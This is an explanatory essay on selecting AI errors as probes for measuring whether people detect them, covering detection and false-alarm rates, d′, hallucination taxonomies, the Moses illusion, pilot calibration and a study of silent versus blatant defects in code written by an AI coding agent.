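# Choosing which kinds of AI errors to use when testing whether people can detect them

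## What a detection probe is and how detection is scored

A detection probe is an item with a known error that researchers show to a person to find out whether the person notices the error. The item may be a paragraph, a piece of code, a medical recommendation or anything else an AI system can produce. Researchers use probes to study skill loss, a decline in what people can do unaided after relying on AI. The number of errors people catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers picked.

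*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. Suppose an AI system writes one of two summaries of that study.

> *First version.* Doctors in Poland, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies that morning, started using an AI tool that flags precancerous lesions called adenomas. Before they had the tool, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%, a relative fall of about 21%.

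> *Second version.* Doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies started using an AI tool that flags precancerous lesions called adenomas. Before they had the tool, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%, a relative fall of about 6%.

If a reader objects to "that morning", we can conclude little more than that they were paying attention. The second error is harder to catch. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, which is about 21% of its starting value, so a reader who objects to "6%" must know the difference between a percentage-point change and a relative change, and must have done the division. Suppose someone's grasp of percentages has weakened after a year of letting AI handle the numbers. They would still catch the error about 2,000 colonoscopies in one morning, so a researcher who used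 only that error would report that nothing had changed.

### Why studies of skill loss count caught errors

Companies and governments expect people who hand work to AI to check the output. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect instructions that guidelines and chat interfaces give users, such as to audit the output, review the claims and double-check for mistakes. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) point out that the Act requires organisations deploying these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

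That gap matters because people learn much of the skill of checking work by doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to step in when the system fails. If the same holds for AI, error detection is the skill to monitor, because it is the one skill people still need after they have delegated everything else.

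Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, based their experiment on this reasoning. They had 52 software engineers write code with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant, and gave everyone a quiz without AI. The quiz covered debugging, code reading and concepts. They left out questions about writing code, on the grounds that an AI query can easily fix a syntax error. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes in its summary of the study that the gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose faults. The quiz came straight after the task and covered a library that was new to everyone, so the result concerns people's failure to gain a skill and can't show that anyone lost one they already had.

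The colonoscopy study does concern experienced people, but its result is contested. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that only nineteen doctors took part, that the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and that secondary measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly. The measure itself is a further problem, because the 22.4% adenoma rate is a share of all colonoscopies, and nobody knows how many of those patients had an adenoma. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would drop even if the doctors had not changed.

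### Probes, clean items and what counts as a catch

Probes get round this because the researcher knows where the errors are. A probe can contain a *planted error* (often called a "seeded" error), which researchers put into the material on purpose, or a *natural error*, which an AI system made on its own in ordinary use. Natural errors are the ones people will meet at work, but someone has to find and confirm each one before it can be used in a test, and a good system may not make many. Gan and Gan recommend planting errors where natural ones are too rare, in cases that someone has otherwise verified. They compare this to software testing, where engineers insert faults to see whether their tests catch them. They also note that a test with planted errors only measures detection of the kinds of error that researchers thought to plant.

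A test also needs *clean items*, which contain no error. Each probe and each clean item then gives the reader one opportunity to be right or wrong, and two figures describe the outcome:

- The *detection rate* is the share of probes whose error the person reports or acts on. Most of the technical literature calls it the hit rate.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean items that the person wrongly reports as faulty.

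The detection score can depend on whether researchers count reporting an error or acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, the experts gave the planted errors clearly lower agreement scores than the correct ratings but rarely changed their own ratings. Counting disagreement would therefore give a fair number of catches, while counting revisions would give few. People can also object to a faulty item for the wrong reason. In the colonoscopy summary, for example, a reader who complained that 28.4% looked too low would have flagged a faulty paragraph without finding the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models rather than people did the checking, separately records whether a rejection names the rule that the item broke, and calls such a catch a "right-reason hit".

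### Why the detection rate needs a partner

Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, each check ten probes and ten clean items. Ana reports nine of the probes and eight of the clean items, while Ben reports six of the probes and one clean item. Ana catches more probes, but she also reports most of the clean items, so her colleagues learn very little from her reports, whereas a report from Ben is usually worth following up. Gan and Gan point out that, at the extreme, someone who rejected every item would appear to have perfect detection.

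Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives. Pooling the output of several reviewers can't reduce the number of errors caught, but it also combines their mistaken complaints, so the increase from 71 to 93 may have come with a little or a great deal of wasted reading.

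Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because it can hide a drop in the share of errors people catch. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from Stanford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another, so assistance seemed to make little difference. But where the AI was wrong, the share of errors people caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they had help, and better judgements where the AI was right offset the loss. The experiment tested people while they had assistance, so it isn't evidence of lasting skill loss, but overall accuracy could hide that kind of loss too.

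### Sensitivity, or d′

Signal detection theory gives psychologists a standard way to combine the two rates. They first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) present the theory and its formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems.

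The idea is that every item gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but clean items give some too, because a correct sentence can be clumsy or a correct number surprising. The reader reports an error whenever the impression passes a certain level, the criterion. Someone with a low criterion reports a lot, which raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. Someone with a high criterion reports little, and both rates fall. What the criterion can't change is how far apart the faulty and the clean items are in the reader's mind. That distance is *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

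d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The function stretches the ends of the scale, since the last few errors are the hardest to catch. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1. In Excel the function is NORMSINV.

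For Ben, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. For Ana, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(80%) is 0.84, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. A d′ of 0 would mean that the reader could not tell faulty items from clean ones. Ben is much better than Ana at telling them apart, even though he caught fewer errors.

For skill loss, the important comparison is of one person at two points in time. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of errors with a 16% false-alarm rate before a year of working with AI, and 69% with a 7% false-alarm rate afterwards. The detection rate has dropped by 15 points, and a researcher who measured only that would probably conclude that the reviewer had lost skill. But d′ is about 2.0 both times, so the reviewer can still tell good work from bad as well as before and has become more trusting. Stanislaw and Todorov report a similar pattern in factories, where quality inspectors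 often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion moves, and it has led to remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were to blame. More trust is still a problem, since errors get through either way, but it calls for a different response than retraining.

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) scored fake and real news items separately and found that people's unaided performance got worse mainly on the fake items and stayed stable on the real ones. People caught fewer fakes but raised no fewer false alarms, which means their sensitivity fell, so a shift in the criterion alone does not explain the result.

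The formula for d′ assumes that the impressions from faulty and clean items follow bell curves of the same width. If they don't, d′ will change with the criterion. The formula also fails when somebody catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of probes and to the number of clean items, before calculating the rates. Estimating d′ precisely also takes many items. In an example from Gan and Gan, 100 faulty and 100 clean items give a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35. The example of Ana and Ben, with ten items of each kind, illustrates the calculation but is too small to support a finding.

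Papers can define hits and false alarms differently, so it helps to check the definitions when comparing results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same formula but counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. With those definitions, Ben would have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and his d′ would still be 1.53.

### A rate for a person, a task and a set of errors

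Sensitivity removes the effect of the reader's suspicion. It does nothing about the choice of errors, and *EduPanel* shows how much that can matter. The AI ratings with planted errors were off by two, three or four points, and the experts wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Combining that 10% with the catch rate for each size of error gives the following values of d′:

| Size of the planted error | Detection rate | d′ |
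|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |

The experts and the task were the same in every row, yet d′ nearly doubles from top to bottom. The study's overall detection rate of 44% is an average over the mix of error sizes the researchers planted, so a different mix would have produced a different rate. Size is also only one of the factors that affect how hard an error is to notice.

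Errors that are very easy or very hard to catch can make a test useless for measuring change. Detection is at its *ceiling* when nearly everyone catches an error, and at its *floor* when hardly anyone does. In both cases, a real change in skill barely moves the detection rate, as happened with the 2,000 colonoscopies in one morning.

A detection rate therefore depends on the person, the task and the set of errors used. If a researcher tested the same experts twice, first with four-point errors and a year later with two-point errors, detection could fall from 55% to 29% even if no expert had become worse at detecting errors.

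## Ways of classifying AI errors by how hard they are to notice

The experts in *EduPanel* caught large errors more often than small ones. Errors on a rating scale have a measurable size, but most AI output is prose or code, where errors don't. To describe those errors, researchers can start from a published classification of what language models get wrong, but these classifications sort errors by content, which is a poor guide to whether a reader will notice them.

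### What the published classifications cover

Researchers call a language model's false or unsupported statements *hallucinations*. The older classifications come from tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a source text. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Saying in a summary that the FDA rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic hallucination. Adding a price that the article never mentioned would be an extrinsic one, even if the price was correct.

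*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader division because chatbots often answer without any source text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it. *Factuality* errors conflict with the real world or can't be confirmed against it. *Faithfulness* errors depart from the user's request, from material the user supplied or from the rest of the answer. The first two rows below show factuality errors, and the other three show faithfulness errors. The examples come from Huang and colleagues.

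| Type of error | Example | What a reader would compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone | The outside world |
| Factual fabrication | The construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" | The outside world |
| Instruction inconsistency | The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that it is Paris | The request |
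| Context inconsistency | A summary puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, while the text says the Great Lakes region | The supplied text |
| Logical inconsistency | A solution reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3 | The rest of the answer |

Other researchers classify errors differently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) puts contradictions within an answer in a separate class, whether or not the facts are right. *HAD* (2025) has eleven categories, including one for details the model left out. *A comprehensive taxonomy* concludes from the many overlapping schemes that the field has not yet agreed on one.

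The right-hand column shows where a reader could find evidence against each type of error, which is the most useful information a content category gives about noticing. It doesn't show whether the reader will look there, and it doesn't separate glaring errors from subtle ones. The claims about the telephone and the tiger are both factuality errors, but far more people would probably believe the telephone claim. Huang and colleagues describe hallucinations in general as "plausible yet nonfactual", but their categories don't account for how plausible an error is.

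Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) chose errors for *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of how chatbots should apologise, by starting from a classification with eight types of error, including mathematical errors and unfounded fabrication. They then had to add their own requirement that a user could plausibly detect the error.

### Properties that affect noticing

To see what makes an error easy or hard to notice, we can take one correct sentence and spoil it in different ways. This one gives the usual UK advice on paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen:

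> Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol up to four times in 24 hours, leaving at least four hours between doses.

| Property | Altered sentence | What a reader needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outward sign of failure | … up to **[value not found]** times in 24 hours … | Nothing beyond reading the sentence |
| Distance from the truth | … up to **forty** times in 24 hours … | A rough idea of how much is too much |
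| Plausibility | … up to **six** times in 24 hours, leaving at least four hours between doses | The actual limit |
| Tone | **The guidance is clear:** adults can take … up to **six** times in 24 hours … | The actual limit, and a willingness to question a confident statement |
| Something missing | Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol up to four times in 24 hours. | The idea that there should be a minimum gap |
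| Knowledge needed | Adults **of any weight** can take … | Knowledge that very light adults may need a lower dose |
| Effort or outside sources needed | **According to a 2019 review of 31 trials,** adults can take … (the model made up the review) | A search for the review |

In code, the equivalent of "[value not found]" is a crash or a failed test. A defect is *blatant* if it shows up in this way and *silent* if the available checks don't reveal it.

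Errors further from the truth are often less plausible, but a larger error can be more plausible than a smaller one. "Six times" is further from the truth than "five times". However, six doses four hours apart fill exactly 24 hours, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would find that it worked. A researcher who graded these two errors by size would probably misjudge which is harder to notice. The same problem arises when researchers sort a chatbot's fabrications into minor and major ones.

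The row on tone applies only to sentences that already contain an error, because confident phrasing doesn't make a correct sentence wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students about their experience of hallucinations. Several said that a model's confidence and clarity could mislead people into believing a wrong answer. One described code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work when it was run.

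Omissions are hard to notice because they leave no wrong words to object to. The shortened paracetamol sentence is true, and a reader will notice that the four-hour gap is missing only if they already expect it. Omissions should therefore be counted separately, as in the study of a model's reasoning discussed later.

Some errors take knowledge to notice, while others take the effort of looking something up. A pharmacist would probably object to "of any weight" at once, while most other readers would have no reason to question it. But a pharmacist would be no more likely than anyone else to notice the made-up review, because the dose is right and only a search would show that the review doesn't exist. Ashktorab and colleagues included both kinds of error in their chatbot conversations. Their fictional user questions a wrong reservation time as soon as she sees it, but discovers an invented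 citation only after looking it up.

Shoufan and Esmaeil's students also described both routes. Of their comments on how they recognise hallucinations, 46% involved a check, usually against another source. The rest described an impression from the answer itself, most often that it seemed illogical or unexpected. One student said they noticed answers far from what they expected even when they didn't know how to solve the problem. These comments cover only errors the students noticed, so they can't show how many the students missed.

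### Subtlety and severity

*Subtlety* is how hard an error is for a given reader to notice under given conditions. *Severity* is how much harm the error would do if nobody noticed it. The altered sentences show that an error can be high in one and low in the other. "Six times" is both subtle and severe, because someone who followed it could take 6 g of paracetamol a day when the limit is 4 g, which risks liver damage. The made-up review is at least as subtle but not severe, because nobody who took the stated dose would come to harm. "Forty times" is the most severe but not subtle, because hardly anyone would believe it.

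Researchers choosing probes can easily confuse how noticeable an error is with how serious it is. A researcher who wants a test to reflect serious risks may pick dramatic errors, find that people catch nearly all of them and conclude that human checking prevents serious harm, even though the test left out the errors most likely to cause it. The planted errors in *EduPanel* can't be used to separate the two properties, because a rating that is off by four points is both easier to notice and more unfair to the teacher than one off by two.

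### The Moses illusion

If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most will answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it is the best-studied case of a plausible substitution that people fail to notice.

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name in a question or statement, in 1981. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, they warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer as worded, and included four questions with a wrong name. Participants who had the relevant knowledge still gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time. In another experiment, participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and missed 26.5% of the errors. Erickson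 and Mattson also found that more people missed the error when the wrong name was more closely related to Noah, and nobody missed it when the name was "Nixon". *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul with the same pattern, in which people missed 29% of closely related substitutes and 16% of loosely related ones.

Lack of knowledge and lack of motivation seem to explain only a small part of why people miss errors in questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested both explanations in four experiments with 914 people, using multiple-choice questions that always included an option for questions that couldn't be answered. In one experiment, they asked participants afterwards about each altered fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Excluding the cases where people didn't know the fact reduced the share of missed errors only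 from 54% to 52%. In another experiment, some participants gained or lost 30 cents per answer and could earn up to €12. They answered about 8 of the 20 faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, compared with 9.6 among participants with no money at stake.

Another suggestion is that people do notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by asking people either to look for wrong words or to ignore them and answer anyway. If people normally noticed the error and allowed for it, looking for wrong words should have been at least as easy as ignoring them. But according to Büttner, people were faster and more accurate when they could ignore the errors.

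The explanation with the most support is *partial matching*. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe it as a two-step process. The reader first compares the whole question with what they remember, then inspects individual words only if the overlap is too small. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water, and the rest of the question fits the story of the Ark, so the reader never inspects the individual words. Nixon has so little in common with Noah that the mismatch is obvious. Partial matching would also explain why "six times" is likely to go unnoticed in the paracetamol sentence, which otherwise looks just like the advice on a packet.

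A wrong name is easier to notice when the sentence emphasizes it. In an experiment by Brédart and Modolo that Büttner lists, people missed 9.2% of the errors in sentences such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and 34.1% when the sentence emphasized something else. A researcher can therefore vary how hard an error is to notice by changing the sentence's emphasis while keeping the error the same.

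The font may also affect whether people notice an error, but the evidence is weaker. Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question, and 88% answered "two" when the font was easy to read, against 53% when it was hard to read. The harder font also cut correct answers to an ordinary question from 88% to 53%, so the students may have become more hesitant in general. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues tested an earlier claim that hard-to-read fonts help people solve counterintuitive maths problems. They pooled the best-known experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. Solving maths problems is a different task, but this result is a good reason not to rely on two small experiments.

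People who miss an error may still have some sense that something is wrong. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, asked people to answer quickly and then rate their confidence. In one experiment, people who fell for the error were 71% confident on average, compared with 87% for correct answers to questions without an error. A test that only counts reported errors would miss this difference.

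We shouldn't expect the percentages to apply to AI output, because the experiments used single trivia questions, and Büttner found that people rated such sentences as clearly different from ordinary written ones. But the experiments do show that people can miss an error even when they know enough to catch it. A missed probe is therefore weak evidence that a person has lost knowledge, unless the researcher also asks about the fact directly, as Speckmann and Unkelbach did.

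### Judging subtlety in advance or measuring it in a pilot

A researcher who wants a test with both subtle and obvious errors can judge in advance which are which, or show the errors to a pilot group and see how many people catch each one.

Judging in advance how hard an error will be to notice takes little effort, and the label doesn't depend on the result. Beucler and colleagues tested this kind of judgement. They took questions with closely related substitutes, like Moses for Noah, and wrote versions with looser ones, like Goliath. Twenty-five people rated how similar each version was to the original question, from 0 to 100. The close substitutes averaged 38.7 and the loose ones 23.2. Another 200 people then answered the questions, each seeing only one kind of substitute. When they had unlimited time, they caught 30.1% of the close substitutes and 47.2% of the loose ones.

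The judges correctly ranked the errors by how hard they were to notice, but the researchers' labels were a poor guide to how often people would notice them. Beucler and colleagues had described the loose substitutes as "easy to spot", yet people missed more than half of them even without time pressure. Anyone who writes an error knows where it is and will struggle to imagine overlooking it, so a researcher who relied on judgement alone could easily end up with a set of "obvious" errors that most people miss.

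A pilot study directly measures how hard each error is to notice, but classifying errors this way can be criticized as circular. Suppose a pilot group catches error A 80% of the time and error B 30% of the time, so the researcher labels B subtle. If "subtle" means only that the group often missed the error, then subtlety can't explain why they missed it, and a finding that people have trouble with subtle errors would only restate the definition.

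The reply is that the pilot results can be used to predict how other people will do. If B is subtle in a useful sense, a new group should also catch it much less often than A. That prediction could be wrong. If the new group caught both errors half the time, the labels would describe only the pilot group. Researchers already rely on such predictions. When Beucler and colleagues chose their questions from Speckmann and Unkelbach's set, they dropped one because earlier participants had caught its error so often that it seemed too easy.

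I think this reply works, but only as far as the prediction has been tested.

A pilot's detection rate can shift with the conditions of the test. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people caught more errors when errors were more common, so a pilot in which half the items are faulty will make errors look easier to notice than they would be at work, where they may be rare. With a five-second limit and a pattern to memorise, participants in Beucler and colleagues' study caught only 13.5% of the close substitutes, less than half as many as without time pressure. The choice of readers can matter even more, since "adults of any weight" would look like an easy error in a pilot with pharmacists and a very hard one with students.

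A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how hard an error is to notice. If half of all readers would catch an error, the detection rate in a pilot of 20 people could easily fall anywhere from 30% to 70% by chance. A researcher who pilots many errors and keeps those with the lowest rates will keep some whose rates were low by chance, and the next group will catch those more often. Without a second pilot, the researcher could mistake this increase for an improvement in skill.

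Researchers also can't tell from pilot figures why people missed an error, so the figures are little help in predicting whether people will notice a new one. The properties in the paracetamol table can explain why people miss an error. Researchers can use them to write errors that should differ in subtlety, then run a pilot to find out whether the errors do differ and by how much.

To detect skill loss, researchers need to use a pilot to set how subtle the errors are before participants start relying on AI, then keep that level in every later test. Suppose a hospital instead ran a new pilot before each yearly test and chose errors that about half of a group of its own doctors caught. If all the doctors were getting worse, the hospital would choose easier errors each year, and the detection rate would stay near 50%.

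## A coding agent that fails visibly or silently

With code, researchers can control whether an error comes with a warning. Many programmers now give tasks to an AI coding agent, a system that writes, edits and runs code on its own. They then run automated tests before accepting the result. The tests expose blatant defects but not silent ones, which the programmer has to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people code with both kinds of defect and recorded how they responded.

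### How often participants fixed the silent defects

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each worked on six short programming tasks, such as calculating how much each member of a club owes. The researchers controlled the agent's code so that each participant received correct code on two tasks, code with a silent defect on two and code with a blatant defect on two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

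They had to run a set of checks and pass them before submitting a task. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and that code could pass and still break a requirement or fail on unusual input. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while code with a blatant defect failed them, with a comment next to the failure explaining what was wrong.

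Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it (4.30 and 4.12 in the first half of the session). Confidence was therefore very little help in identifying missed errors here, though it was some help in Beucler and colleagues' work on the Moses illusion.

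Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Most participants did try to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the required checks, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced where these efforts broke down:

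- In 23 tasks, the checking was generic. Participants reran the supplied example, for instance, or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for.
- In 40 tasks, they examined something that could go wrong in that particular task. In 35 of these, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong total.
- In five of those 35 tasks, they had the evidence in front of them and didn't realise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. That left 26 successful repairs.
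- Participants fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted test.

The four failed repairs mean that the 39% slightly understates how many defects participants noticed.

People who rated themselves as better programmers fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough because the sample had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The trend is still encouraging for using silent defects to measure skill loss, because a test of a skill should give higher scores to people who have more of it. Experience with AI agents showed no relation to how many defects people fixed.

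The rate also rose during the session, from 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first three tasks to 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions, so anyone who had missed a silent defect could learn that passing code had been wrong. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second.

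This improvement could mean that participants had become better at finding defects, or that they had become more suspicious of everything the agent wrote. The tasks with correct code could have helped to separate these explanations, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly objected to that code. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the increase came from greater suspicion.

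### Six silent defects of very different difficulty

The 39% is an average over six defects, and participants fixed some of them far more often than others.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts: merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attendance: list who checked in to each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
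| Equipment: show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Waitlist: queue members by when they joined | Keeps a member's first request in the file, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Tags: merge duplicate labels, ignoring capital letters | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final step | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Billing: add up charges and subtract refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

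Conflicts had a one-character defect. The code compared the start of one class with the end of the previous one using "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If a room had one class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, the code would treat them as a single class from 9 to 11. The output would be correct for two classes that clearly overlapped or had an hour between them. Only a class that started exactly when the previous one ended would expose the defect, and participants had to think of that case unprompted.

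The defect in Billing was easier to find, probably because the task mentioned refunds. If a member has an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the total should be zero, but the faulty code would give $50. Anyone who worked through the requirements and tried each type of payment would see that the total was wrong, even without special knowledge of Python.

Participants spent more time on Conflicts than on Billing (an average of 8.7 minutes versus 6.1), yet 11 of 12 missed the defect in Conflicts. Their average confidence was somewhat lower on Conflicts (4.08) than on Billing (4.50), but still high given how many missed the defect.

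Only about a dozen people saw each defect, so the percentages are uncertain. By the usual calculation, 1 success in 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 38%, and 9 in 12 with a true rate as low as 43%. Conflicts was almost certainly harder than Billing, but the four defects ranked between them could easily change order with another group. Equipment and Waitlist contain nearly the same mistake, and their success rates, 33% and 45%, differ by only one person.

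All six defects are silent, but that label depends on the checks as much as on the defect. If the researchers had added a check with a charge and a matching refund, the Billing defect would have been blatant with the same code. Security flaws in working programs are often silent too. But people may or may not notice a defect that the tests missed, and the rates of 8% and 75% show how widely this can vary.

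The Conflicts defect would be close to useless for measuring skill loss, because its detection rate was already so low that it could hardly fall further. The Billing defect leaves far more room to record a decline.

Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their six-person pilot did not reveal the difference in difficulty. If the pilot followed the same plan as the main study, with two silent defects per person, only about two people would have seen each defect. A pilot that small can reveal interface problems, but it can't distinguish a defect that 8% of people catch from one that 75% catch.

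### What a failed check tests

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they do not report a resolution rate for the blatant defects. That rate would mean little, because participants could not submit a task until the checks passed. Almost everyone who finished a task with a blatant defect must therefore have repaired it.

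When a check fails, participants learn that the code is faulty before they have looked at it. They then have to find the cause and fix it, though in this study the comment next to the failed check revealed much of the cause. Repair can still be hard. One participant sent the agent ten messages and ran the checks six times on a blatant defect, and the study's records don't show whether the repair worked. People might lose the skill of repair by relying on AI, but it needs to be scored separately from detection.

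If researchers combine blatant and silent defects in one score, the blatant ones can hide a large change in how many silent ones people fix. Suppose participants had fixed all 71 blatant defects for which the study has usable data. Together with the 28 silent defects they fixed, that would make 99 out of 142, or 70%. If, after a year of relying on AI, the same people still fixed every blatant defect but only 20% of the silent ones, about half as many as before, the combined rate would fall only to 60%.

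The study also can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the defect, because the blatant defects came with a warning and were much cruder than the silent ones. Depending on the task, the faulty function returned nothing, an empty result, the input unchanged or a blank status for every machine. A participant who ran the supplied example once would probably have seen the problem without any failed check. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving all participants the same defect, such as the merged back-to-back classes, and giving only half of them a check that catches it.

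### Whether a visible failure makes people check more carefully

Blatant defects may still affect a test's results, because seeing one could change how people treat the next item. Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One recalled that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". If obvious errors generally have this effect, the detection rate for a subtle error will depend partly on what the person saw just before it.

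The experiment shows no clear sign of this. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a blatant one in the same round and 40% of those that came after. The comparison is imperfect because each participant went through the same order of conditions twice, so half of the tasks counted as "before" were in the second round, when the participant had already met a blatant defect in the first.

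Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success undoes the effect.

The evidence for this is thin, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the main statistical test only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.046). The tasks also varied by position in the sequence, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 make 13 out of 35, while the 40% reported for all silent defects after a blatant one would be 14.

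The drop is also oddly large. If a visible failure gave people only a short boost, their detection rate should have returned to about 39%, the average for the whole study, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps a success right after a failure makes people unusually trusting, but it is at least as likely that these six people happened to do badly. The 50% rate right after a failure is also not far above the average.

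An older experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), found a much longer effect. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening the relevant readings before accepting it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

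Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. Among the students who went through twenty correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not appear to narrow. The students who had seen the early failure regained their stated trust in the aid over those twenty diagnoses, but they kept checking the readings.

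The two experiments required different kinds of checking, which may explain why their results differ. The students had about four hours of training and knew which readings went with which fault, so a careful student could open all the relevant readings. The programmers had to invent a test that would expose a defect they knew nothing about. A visible failure can make a person more willing to check, but seeing one program return an empty result doesn't help anyone predict that the next will mishandle back-to-back classes. The early and later failures on the spacecraft were also the same kind of error, a wrong diagnosis.

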